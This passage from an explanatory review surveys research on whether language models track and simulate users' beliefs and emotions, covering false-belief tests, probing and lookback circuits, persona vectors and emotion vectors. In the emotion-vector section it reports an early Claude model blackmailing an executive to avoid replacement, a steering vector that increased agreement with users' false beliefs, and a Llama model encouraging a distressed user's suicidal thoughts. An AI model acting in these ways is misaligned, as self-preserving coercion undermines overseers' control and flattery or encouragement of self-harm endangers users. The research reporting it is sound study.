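Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, trace much of the disagreement over these tests to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Suppose people see an action *A* and infer a mental state *M* = *f*(*A*), while a model infers *M*′ = *f*′(*A*). Some researchers ask whether the model's behaviour matches people's (whether *M*′ matches *M*), while others ask whether the computation behind it does (whether *f*′ matches *f*). The passes Kosinski reported are evidence about behaviour, whereas Ullman altered the tests to probe the computation.

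Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own forehead. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself.

They want future tests to focus on computation. But whether a model simulates people is a slightly different question from whether it computes as people do. A model could simulate how a person's state changes by a method that no human brain uses, or it could copy a human shortcut exactly and simulate nothing.

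A language model can pass a false-belief test in several ways that don't involve simulation. Developers may have trained it on published examples that earlier versions failed, which Hu and colleagues compare to adding entries to a multiplication table. It may also rely on general knowledge. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. Even a model that tracks what each character saw needs only a summary of each character's beliefs and a rule about where people look.

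Failures are ambiguous too. A model may fail because it misunderstands transparency, loses track of a long story or reads too much into a detail. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the transparent bag. Anyone watching the scene would find this obvious, but a reader may take it as a hint that Sam has to rely on the label. A model could make that mistake and still predict quite well how a user will take a piece of advice. A failure is more informative when the model has shown that it understood the story, and when it has already been told the person's state of mind, as GPT-5 had been when it made its forecasts in DialToM.

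Defenders of the models reply that people use shortcuts too. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which human participants also did worse on the altered stories, although the models' scores fell further. They add that psychologists disagree about how people infer others' mental states. People may reason from a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions, imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or recognise the mental state directly from visible cues.

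People also make mistakes that some models don't. Adults who know where an object is tend to let this influence their predictions of where a mistaken person will look, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 showed no such bias. It gave a probability of about 100% to the container where the character believed the object to be, whether or not the story revealed the true location. GPT-5 did better than people at the task, but a faithful simulation of a person reading the same story would have to predict the human error.

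The reply that people also use shortcuts is a fair objection to holding models to a standard that people don't meet, but it doesn't support the case for simulation. If people often pass these tests by using shortcuts, a model that scores as well as people may be using them too.

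## How does a model keep track of what someone believes?

A model's answers to false-belief questions rarely show how it reached them. Since 2024, researchers have therefore looked inside open models for the steps between reading a story and stating what a character believes.

### Separating a belief from the facts

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used pairs of stories that differed only in what a character saw. In one pair, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They then trained two probes on each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens. One probe predicted whether the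 statement was true, and the other predicted whether Noor believed it.

Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Both could be detected from some heads, so a probe could also pick out cases where Noor believed a false statement.

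Steering Mistral towards that combination raised its accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66% and lowered it on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. The steering could work just by making the model more likely to answer that someone's belief is false, so a better measure is how often it gets both versions of a story right. This rose from 31% to 58% in Mistral, but only from 37% to 38% in DeepSeek-7B, where the steering mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

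*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues) added control tasks to check that such probes weren't relying on accidental patterns. It found that larger models and fine-tuned models represented other people's beliefs better. Neither study traced how a network works out what someone believes.

### Looking up a belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the computation from beginning to end in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, two people work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other did. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

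Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism they found a lookback. It works a little like a library, where the same number appears in the catalogue and on the spine of a book. The number on the spine is the address, the number in the catalogue is the pointer, and the book is the payload. In a transformer, the later token turns its pointer into a query vector *q*, and the earlier token turns its address into a key vector *k*. The attention between them is proportional to

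exp(*q*·*k* / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the two vectors. A pointer and an address that match give a large *q*·*k*, so attention copies the payload from the earlier token to the later one.

The model uses labels for the order in which things appear, which Prakash and colleagues call ordering IDs. Bob is the first character whatever his name is, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. To answer the question about Bob and the bottle, the model goes through four steps:

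| Step | What happens | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The words for the characters and objects carry the labels "first" and "second" | 20–34 |
| Binding | The word "beer" receives the labels of Bob and the bottle as an address, next to its own label, "first drink" | 33–38 |
| Binding lookback | The labels of Bob and the bottle reach the last token of the prompt as a pointer, match the address at "beer" and fetch "first drink" | around 34 |
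| Answer lookback | "First drink" becomes a new pointer, which leads back to "beer" and fetches the word itself | 52–56 |

The evidence comes from running the model on two stories, copying activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes as the account predicts. In the clearest of these experiments, the first drink in the original story was beer, but the question was what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answer was "coffee". In the other story, Carla and her cup came first, and the drink was tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from the other story into the original. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the activations held the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was wrong in both stories but makes sense if the activations held the label "first drink".

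One test of the binding step reversed the order of the two sentences without changing any words, so "beer" became the second drink. Copying each drink's activations into the same word in the original story could therefore change the word's labels but not its meaning. Doing this between layers 33 and 38 switched the model's answer to the other drink.

They also swapped the labels of the characters and objects. This alone had little effect, because the pointer and the address come from the same labels and changed together. But when they kept the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model answered with the other drink.

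A third lookback handles what characters see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should say that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story in which the character could see the other's actions into one in which they couldn't. Copying at the sentence about visibility gave the character the missing knowledge in layers 10 to 23. Copying at the question worked only after layer 31. Between these two ranges, neither worked alone, but copying at both places did. A lookback between layers 24 and 31 would explain this, since it needs a pointer and an address that match. This lookback probably fetches the label of the person being watched, but stories with two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

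The larger Llama-3.1-405B and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results. However, Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories that the models answered correctly, and their prompt stated the rules, including that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right only 31% of the time when the story mentioned visibility. With three characters, none of the three main models consistently handled visibility. Preliminary evidence suggests that the same steps occur when models process the stories Zhu and colleagues used, although the labels occupied different directions in the activations.

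Models can also make the connection without order labels. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a pointer that the network copies to the associated item and that leads directly to the answer, whatever the answer's place in the order. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) identifies a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that handles updates by passing on the changed connection and using it when the model is asked a question.

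### Stated and inferred beliefs

A model has to infer Bob's belief about the cup from what he saw, but users often say what they think. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* compares the two cases in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models of about 7 billion parameters. A typical item states that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is actually red.

Stated and inferred beliefs share part of the activation space, so an edit learned on one kind also changed answers about the other. Changing what a character had seen reversed inferred beliefs in about 99% of cases but left stated beliefs almost unchanged. The shared part holds only the colour, and editing it changed the model's answer about the real cup as strongly as its answer about Anna's belief. A separate set of directions, active where the question is asked, selects between Anna's belief and the facts.

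This arrangement could separate a user's beliefs from the model's own without a dedicated record of what the user believes. When the quizmaster mentions the Great Wall, the network would need to look up only the words in which they stated their belief and a cue that calls for their view instead of the truth.

### From story characters to users

A user is harder to keep track of than Bob, because the conversation may wander for several turns and nobody asks the model what the user believes. Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, tested this with Qwen3-8B and 121 facts that people often get wrong, including the one about the Great Wall. GPT-5-mini played users who believed a claim, disbelieved it or were unsure. After the opening message, the conversation went off topic for three to six turns and then returned to the claim with a neutral question.

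Kamdar trained probes at the last token of the user's final message and tested them on new facts. The probes identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a classifier based on word counts and about 33% for guessing. The gap was much smaller right after the opening message, where the probes scored 93.1% and the word-count classifier scored 86.4%.

The network could have carried the belief forward through the off-topic turns or retrieved it again at the end. To test this, Kamdar blocked the last token from attending to the user's opening message in every layer and trained new probes, whose accuracy fell to 38–40%. The last token could still attend to everything in between, including the assistant's first reply, so a running estimate passed from turn to turn should have partly survived.

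A probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%. This shows that the two kinds of information depend on different sources, as we would expect. The model learned facts about the Great Wall in pretraining and can recall those facts when the final question mentions the wall, but it can learn what this user thinks only from the conversation.

Kamdar also tried and failed to steer the model from treating the user as a disbeliever to treating them as a believer. The directions for different facts had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15, so there may be no general direction for "the user believes this". Timing could also matter. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual early in a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and that steering along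 the same direction can have very different effects at different points.

This is one small study that used simulated users and an 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Blocking attention shows that the most easily readable signal depends on access to the original message, but Kamdar points out that it doesn't prove there is no lasting state.

The evidence on how models track what users want is broader than the evidence on how they track beliefs. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models of up to about 70 billion parameters in conversations where users look for things like restaurants and hotels. Just before the model searched its database, probes could often identify which kinds of requirement the user had set, such as an area or a price range, but they could identify the exact value, such as "north", only 18–31% of the time. This rose to 62–94%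 when the researchers added the name of the requirement to the text, so that the next thing to write was its value. The models seem to keep track of the kinds of requirement the user has set and retrieve the exact values as they write.

Dokme and Heck also blocked attention to the words in which the user had stated a value. The share of correct values fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking other stretches of text of the same length had almost no effect. This confirms that the models depend on the user's original words. It is weaker evidence against a running record than Kamdar's result, because they blocked attention from all later tokens, not only the last one, so a network that normally copied the value forward would have had nothing to copy.

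### No running picture of the whole scene

If a chatbot kept a complete model of its user, it would presumably revise that model as each message arrived. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for this kind of updating using texts about objects in boxes. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes and then a series of changes, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the language model has to complete the sentence.

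One set of probes was trained to find where every object was, and another to find only whether each object was in the queried box. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for the whole scene scored below 0.3 on objects mentioned in the text, where guessing scores about 0.12. The probes for the queried box scored almost 0.9, where guessing scores 0.5. If guessing counts as zero, Garg's normalised score *U* is at most about 0.20 for the whole scene and about 0.80 for the queried box.

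Other probes could detect that the text had mentioned an object, but the network hadn't sorted the objects by box. The probes did no better when Tang and colleagues tried them at the full stop before the question, before the network could have used the question to discard the rest of the scene.

The box's earlier and final contents became readable at about the same depth, which suggests that the last token gathers all the relevant changes at once. If the model had replayed the changes in order once it had the question, the earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than the final contents.

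This method leads to odd mistakes. When the text describes an object being removed from a box, the network tags the object, which makes the model less likely to name it anywhere, not just among that box's contents. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict errors that existing tests had missed, and then confirmed them. A model that kept a separate, up-to-date record for each box wouldn't need such a tag.

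A model can therefore perform well without keeping a running picture. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B could say where objects ended up in short stories almost perfectly. People reading under time limits got 65 to 76% of the most complex stories right. The study tested only answers, so it doesn't show whether the large models used the method Tang and colleagues found.

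Tang and colleagues suspect that the models don't update their picture because the text names every object, so the network can always find it later. This limits the comparison with users, because a user's growing impatience may not appear in any single phrase. It could show only across several shorter and shorter messages, and a network might do better to keep a running estimate of it. A search for a lasting emotional state in a language model failed to find one, but a mood that the model attributes to someone else is a different thing to look for.

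### When a belief changes

When a user learns something that changes a belief, both the old belief and the new one remain in the conversation. A transformer can't revise its activations at earlier tokens, because the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Whether the model keeps track of the user's current belief therefore depends on which mention it uses when processing later tokens.

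Dokme and Heck measured how much models rely on a user's original mention of a choice. They used pairs of conversations that were identical except for a final cue, which either kept the choice or replaced it. Hiding the original mention reduced the model's preference for that choice by an average of 14.7 log-probability units when the choice was still current, and by 6.3 when the user had replaced it. The models took the change into account, but the outdated mention still had a considerable influence. When Llama-8B acted on an outdated choice in normal use, hiding the old mention corrected 47 of 121 errors.

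Models show the opposite problem when asked about the past. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) gave six models conversations in which someone changes their mind at a known point. In one conversation, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about what Alex believes now, what Alex believed before, and when the belief changed.

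| Model | Current belief | Earlier belief | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3% | 40.9% | 76.1% |
| Mistral Large | 65.7% | 40.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 27.6% | 75.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 64.9% | 30.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9% | 12.1% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.0% | 15.6% | 53.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 27.7% | 67.5% |

On average, the models did little better than chance when asked about earlier beliefs. The two smallest Llama models did much worse than chance, probably because they often chose the new belief. The early part of the conversation was still in the models' context, so they either never inferred what Alex believed at the time or couldn't retrieve it afterwards.

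This matters for simulation because people remember having changed their minds. Someone who has just discovered that they were wrong about the booking may be embarrassed or annoyed, unlike someone who knew the rule all along. A model that tracks only the current belief would predict the same reaction from both. These models are all much weaker than the strongest of late 2026. Also, another language model wrote the conversations and marked the changes with cues such as "Actually", so real conversations could be harder.

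An informal experiment with Llama-3.2-3B changed who the user was instead of what the user believed. In each conversation, someone from one age group wrote the first two messages and someone from another wrote the next three. In one, a child asks about dinosaurs and then says their mother is taking over. In another, a child asks about a pirate teddy bear, and the next user asks for a memo on project deadlines without announcing the change. Age probes, trained on conversations released by Chen and colleagues, switched to the new user's age group almost immediately after an announcement and within about two turns without one.

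The estimate therefore changes quickly, as it must to keep a user model up to date. But words like "dinosaurs" and "memo" are strong clues to age, so the probes may have been following the topic. The experiment also didn't bring the child back, though an immediate return to the "child" estimate still wouldn't show much. A better test would check whether the model has kept track of what the child knew and what only the mother had been told.

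### Does rebuilding a belief rule out simulation?

In these experiments, models seem to keep the text and look up a belief when it is needed. A simulation has a state that changes from one moment to the next, so the results could be taken as evidence that models don't simulate their users.

But a state doesn't have to be stored to be real. Suppose that *F* updates the user's state after each message, *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on. After three messages, the state is

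*z*₃ = *F*(*F*(*F*(*z*₀, *m*₁), *m*₂), *m*₃).

The right-hand side depends only on the starting state and the messages, so a network that still has the messages can compute *z*₃ from scratch at each token. Similarly, a chess player can plan the next move by looking at a board or by reconstructing the position from a list of moves.

Small transformers do something like this. The networks that Shai and colleagues trained had a readable belief at every position in the text, although they had no separate memory to store it in.

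Storing and rebuilding differ partly in how much memory and computation they need. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with an added persistent state that takes up the same amount of memory however long the interaction lasts. An ordinary transformer has to attend to the whole stored conversation for every new token, but it doesn't have to select in advance which information will matter. Prakash and colleagues suggest that lookbacks develop for this reason, because a model processes a story before it sees the questions and so leaves useful information where it can retrieve it later.

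The same paper on persistent states also points to a way to tell the two apart. An observation stored in such a state can still affect later predictions after the text containing it is gone. In an ordinary chatbot, researchers could let the first few turns run normally and then hide the user's original message from all later tokens, leaving the activations from the turns in between unchanged. If the model still treated the quizmaster as someone who believes the myth, the network must have copied that belief forward. If it no longer did, it must have been going back to the original message. The assistant's replies would have to avoid mentioning the belief, or the model could recover it from them. Kamdar's experiment comes close to this test, but it blocked only one token and measured what a probe could read, not what the model did.

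Neither result would settle whether the model simulates the user. Whether the network copies a belief forward or looks it up, that belief could be one entry in a summary or the starting point for a forecast.

Lookbacks have an important limit in forecasting because they need something to look back at. The quizmaster's present belief is in the conversation, but their reaction to a blunt correction isn't, because the chatbot hasn't sent one. To predict the reaction before writing anything, the network would have to compute it within its layers from the quizmaster's state and some representation of the planned reply. A model that reasons in writing can more easily write a draft, look back at it as it would at any other text, and estimate how the user would take it.

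To test whether a chatbot internally predicts a user's reaction, researchers could instruct it to be either blunt or gentle and have it talk to either the quizmaster or an astronomer who prefers plain speaking. Just before the reply begins, they would probe the activations for how the user will react. If the activations held only the user's traits and the planned tone, bluntness should shift the probe's prediction in the same direction for both users. If the network had predicted each user's reaction, bluntness should make the probe rate the quizmaster as more likely to object and the astronomer as less likely. As with the behavioural test in the first section, both users would need to be unusual.

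None of the studies described here included this test. When Prakash and colleagues, Kamdar, and Tang and colleagues probed or edited the network, they were all looking for facts that the text had already settled.

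## Does a model represent the user and its own character in the same way?

In a chat transcript, a language model processes the words of two main characters, the user and the assistant. Developers train the model to play the assistant, and much of the research on characters inside language models concerns that role. If a model represents both characters in the same way, we should also be able to learn something from this research about how it represents the user.

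### The assistant as one character among many

In 2025, researchers introduced persona vectors, directions in activation space that correspond to character traits. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It compares two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without, and takes the difference between their averages:

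*v* = mean(*h* | trait) − mean(*h* | no trait).

Researchers can steer with *v* to strengthen or weaken the trait, or monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along *v*.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to compare whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over its answers to get a vector. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average vector for the roles it fully adopted.

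Steering along this axis changes how readily a model takes on another identity. When Qwen played an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a harmful character.

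All of these activations came from the model's own answers, so the axis describes the character that the model is playing. The user matters only as an influence on that character. In conversations with simulated users, the models stayed close to the assistant character when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users talked about emotional problems or asked about the models' nature. In one conversation with a distressed simulated user, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

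A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted the model's next position on the axis fairly well (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77), but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer (*R*² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message. But messages in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so a slow change over the conversation could produce a similar result. Either way, these experiments show that a user's distress affects the assistant's character, but not how the network represents that distress.

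*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This theory explains why models that learn to write insecure code may also start expressing a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes the assistant more like a malicious character. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it isn't a sign of malice, and the wider change doesn't occur.

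Lu and colleagues found some support for this theory when they steered two models that had only been pretrained. Steering them towards the assistant character made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants, so the assistant seems to build on human characters learned in pretraining.

The argument from prediction also applies to users. Marks and colleagues argue that predicting a web forum discussion would require simulating the people in it, and a chatbot's user is much like one of those people. The argument has the same limits here, and "simulate" has the same looser sense as in janus's essay. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the theory, says the company is unsure how complete the theory is and whether it will still hold as post-training grows. Directly comparing how a model represents the user and its own character requires a property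 that researchers can measure in both.

### Finding 171 emotions

Emotion is such a property. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from the researchers' employer, Anthropic. Stronger models have come out since, but most other evidence about what happens inside chatbots comes from open models weaker than Sonnet 4.5.

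The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each one, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that way, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They recorded the activations while the model processed the stories and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If *h̄*ₑ is the average for emotion *e*, its vector is

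*v*ₑ = *h̄*ₑ − (1/171) Σ_j *h̄*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions along which activations vary in unemotional dialogues, because these could reflect things like topic or format.

The vectors affect what the model does. In one test, Claude plays a company's AI system that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to 0%. The "loving" vector made Claude more likely to go along with users' implausible beliefs.

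An emotion vector that is active on the user's words doesn't necessarily represent what the user feels. In one example, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and wants help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user was just as cheerful. They interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. A probe meant to measure the user's fear could therefore detect danger that the user hasn't noticed.

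The vectors also change when the speaker does. The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotional tone, such as one from someone planning to drive all night after 24 hours without sleep. The activations at the end of the message were almost unrelated to those at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply (*r* = 0.11). The activations at the colon closely predicted the emotions in the first 20 tokens of the reply (*r* = 0.87), better than those from the user's message did (*r* = 0.59). The model had therefore largely settled the tone of the reply before writing it. A prediction of the user's reaction would have to concern the turn after the reply.

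### "I" and "you"

In ordinary conversations, people's emotions often match or depend on each other, which makes it hard to tell whose emotion a probe is detecting. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore had a model write dialogues in which the human and the AI each had a randomly chosen emotion, so that an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. For each emotion, they then calculated four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and who was speaking:

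| | While the human speaks | While the assistant speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two "present speaker" vectors were very similar, and so were the two "other speaker" vectors. The model represented the human's anger while the human spoke in much the same way as the assistant's anger while the assistant spoke. If it had represented the user and the assistant separately, the vectors in each row should have matched.

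The present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, so moving the activations along one leaves the reading on the other almost unchanged. The network can therefore represent an angry user and a calm assistant at the same token without mixing them up. This is similar to keeping the user's beliefs separate from the model's own.

The directions work like "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear sign of directions reserved for the human or the assistant, although they can't rule them out. They got much the same vectors when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogue as a story the assistant was telling.

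### Reacting to the other speaker

The other-speaker vectors seem to include some information about how the present speaker will react. The researchers steered Claude with both kinds of vector after a user had written only "Hi, Claude." The present-speaker vector for "afraid" made Claude write as if it were frightened, while the other-speaker vector made it tell the user that they were safe. The other-speaker vector for "angry" produced an apology. Some results were much less clear. For example, the vector for "calm" led to a rambling reply about people who are "just friends".

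The angles between the vectors fit this interpretation. The other-speaker vector for "angry" was closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of about 0.35. The one for "nervous" was closest to "impatient" and "grumpy". Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers made the dialogues. The model that wrote them may have done better when the two assigned emotions went naturally together, as with an angry person and an apologetic assistant.

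These are links between one person's emotion and another's reaction, which is part of what a simulation needs. But the reaction in the steering experiment was the assistant's, which a chatbot has to write anyway. Since the directions are shared, similar links may help the network predict how a user will respond to an impatient assistant. Even then, a general rule that anger tends to produce apologies would apply to everyone. To predict how a particular user will react, the network has to combine the emotion with what sets that person apart, such as a habit of arguing back.

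### The search for a lasting mood

People's moods usually outlast the sentence that expresses them. Someone who has just had bad news will probably still be upset while asking about train times. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a representation of such a mood that would be present throughout a speaker's turns, whether or not the emotion was relevant.

They created dialogues that began by describing how one speaker felt. They then trained a single probe to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker had, using the activations during that speaker's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

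| What the speaker did | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hid it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talked about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Told a story about characters with another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discussed someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The probe that produced these scores didn't work on other text, so they aren't strong evidence for a lasting mood. When the researchers ran it on a large collection of natural documents, it responded only weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

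Such quirks could have come from the way the researchers made the dialogues. In four of the five scenarios, a language model was given the speaker's emotion before it wrote the speaker's words, so it may have left traces of the emotion even where it was instructed to hide it. For the neutral topics, the researchers added an emotional introduction to existing dialogues, so the speaker's words couldn't depend on the emotion. The probe's score there, 38.6%, is the lowest of the five but still far above chance, and it is probably the most informative. However, the introduction stated the emotion outright, and attention could have retrieved it from there at each token.

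A related experiment studied hidden emotions separately, using dialogues in which a character conceals a feeling. In one, Cameron is desperate after missing a promotion but calmly tells a colleague that the other candidate will do well. The vectors from these dialogues represented the hiding more than the feeling. The anger vector was active when people said things like "I am not angry" in situations where they might well be angry. Adding such a vector usually made a character deny the emotion. These vectors could help a chatbot recognise that a user who claims to be fine may not be, but they don't record the user's mood.

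Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if a lasting emotional state exists, the network may represent it nonlinearly, which their probes would miss. Alternatively, the information may remain in the keys and values stored for the earlier text, where attention can retrieve it when relevant. This would resemble the lookbacks that Llama-3-70B uses to track beliefs.

They found some evidence of such retrieval in 16 short texts, each about two people with different emotions. When a text mentioned one person again, that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. The network had evidently linked each emotion to the right person, even though it didn't keep both active throughout.

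Emotional context can also carry over to nearby words. In another experiment, a user wrote that their marriage had been going well in one version and badly in the other, then described the same anniversary party in both. Representations in the later layers still differed between the two versions during the description of the party, although the difference was mostly small.

### One vocabulary, different characters

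These results could mean that the model has no lasting representation of any particular user. The directions encode whether an emotion belongs to the person speaking or the other person, and nothing else about who that person is. The results are evidence against the simplest kind of user model, in which a dedicated part of the residual stream stores the user's mood and each new message updates it. But as with beliefs, the network can represent a person without storing a running record.

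We don't know how much the network retrieves. Suppose two users are equally angry, but one forgave several mistakes earlier in the conversation and the other complained about every one. A network that retrieves only "angry" would predict that both users will react to an apology in the same way. Researchers could check whether the "relieved" and "resentful" vectors, both among the 171, activate differently for the two users after the same apology. They could also use these vectors to look for a forecast of each user's reaction before the assistant replies, as in the test with the quizmaster and the astronomer.

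The shared directions also support another interpretation, that the model treats the user as a character like any other. Emotion vectors strongly influence what the assistant does, so they may also shape what the network expects a user to write. These vectors seem to come largely from pretraining, as the persona selection model would predict. Emotion activations just before the assistant's reply correlated at 0.83 between the model before post-training and the model after it for neutral prompts, and at 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones.

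The philosopher Iwan Williams reaches a similar view in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which asks whether language models have states that work like pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Williams points out that being happy is different from thinking that someone else is happy. Since Claude uses the same vectors for its own character and for others, Williams suggests that these vectors may work more like beliefs about what various characters feel, with the assistant as one of those characters.

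One objection is that the assistant's emotions are special because the model acts on them when it writes. Williams replies that an actor's idea of a character's pain also guides the performance, without the actor being in pain. He also accepts that the overlap doesn't settle the matter. Human brains probably use some of the same mechanisms for their own and other people's emotions, and an unidentified mechanism could mark some of the model's states as its own.

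Beliefs about a character's feelings, as described in this argument, are the kind a chatbot needs about its user, and they can be part of either a summary or a simulation. The shared vectors therefore show that the model describes the user and the assistant in the same terms, but not that it does so in equal detail. A novelist can likewise use the same words for the feelings of a heroine and a minor character, but describe the heroine's more fully.

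A model probably represents its own character in more detail than it represents the user. Post-training shapes the assistant over a huge number of examples, so much of its character is already in the network's parameters when a conversation begins. Unless the software supplies notes from earlier chats, the network can get information specific to a new user only from the conversation, and has to fill in the rest from what it learned about people in general in training.

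## Can a model play out the user's side of the conversation?

When the software opens a user turn, a chatbot's network has to write what the user says next. In the notation of the first section, it has to produce *g*(*T*(*z*, *a*)), the user's likely reply after reading the message *a*. This is the most direct behavioural test of whether a model can simulate how a user will respond. Passing it shows that the model can do this when made to, but not that it does so while answering.

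### Continuing in the user's role

Shekkizhar and colleagues ran this test on 11 open models: eight Qwen3.5 models, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7. The model first answers a question, such as a school maths problem from the GSM8K collection. The software adds the answer to the conversation, opens a user turn and lets the model continue, without telling it to play a role. A second model, GPT-5.4 mini, then decides whether the new message is a "genuine follow-up", meaning one that reacts to something specific in the conversation. Asking where a distance in the answer came from would count, but repeating the question, carrying on as the assistant or setting a new task would not. On a sample of these messages, GPT-5.4 mini agreed with human annotators 90.5% of the time.

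The results depend heavily on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable next token. At temperature 1, it samples each token at random according to the probabilities the model computed.

| Qwen3.5 model (parameters) | Maths problems solved | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 0 | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
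| 2 billion | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| 4 billion | 86.5% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| 9 billion | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 27 billion | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| 35 billion | 95.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| 122 billion | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| 397 billion | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

The larger models solved far more problems, but they didn't get steadily better at reacting to the solutions. At temperature 0, the Qwen models mostly repeated the original question word for word. The gpt-oss models usually restated the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 tended to write plans for answering the question. The gpt-oss models did better on graduate-level science questions, where they wrote genuine follow-ups 17 to 21% of the time.

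The zeros at temperature 0 overstate the failure. Suppose a model gives 30% probability to an exact copy of the question and 22% to genuine reactions, spread over hundreds of wordings. At temperature 0 it will produce the copy every time. The rate at temperature 1 is a better measure of what the network has learned, because it is roughly the total probability the model gives to reactions. For the 27-billion-parameter model, that rate is about a fifth on maths problems and a third on the science questions.

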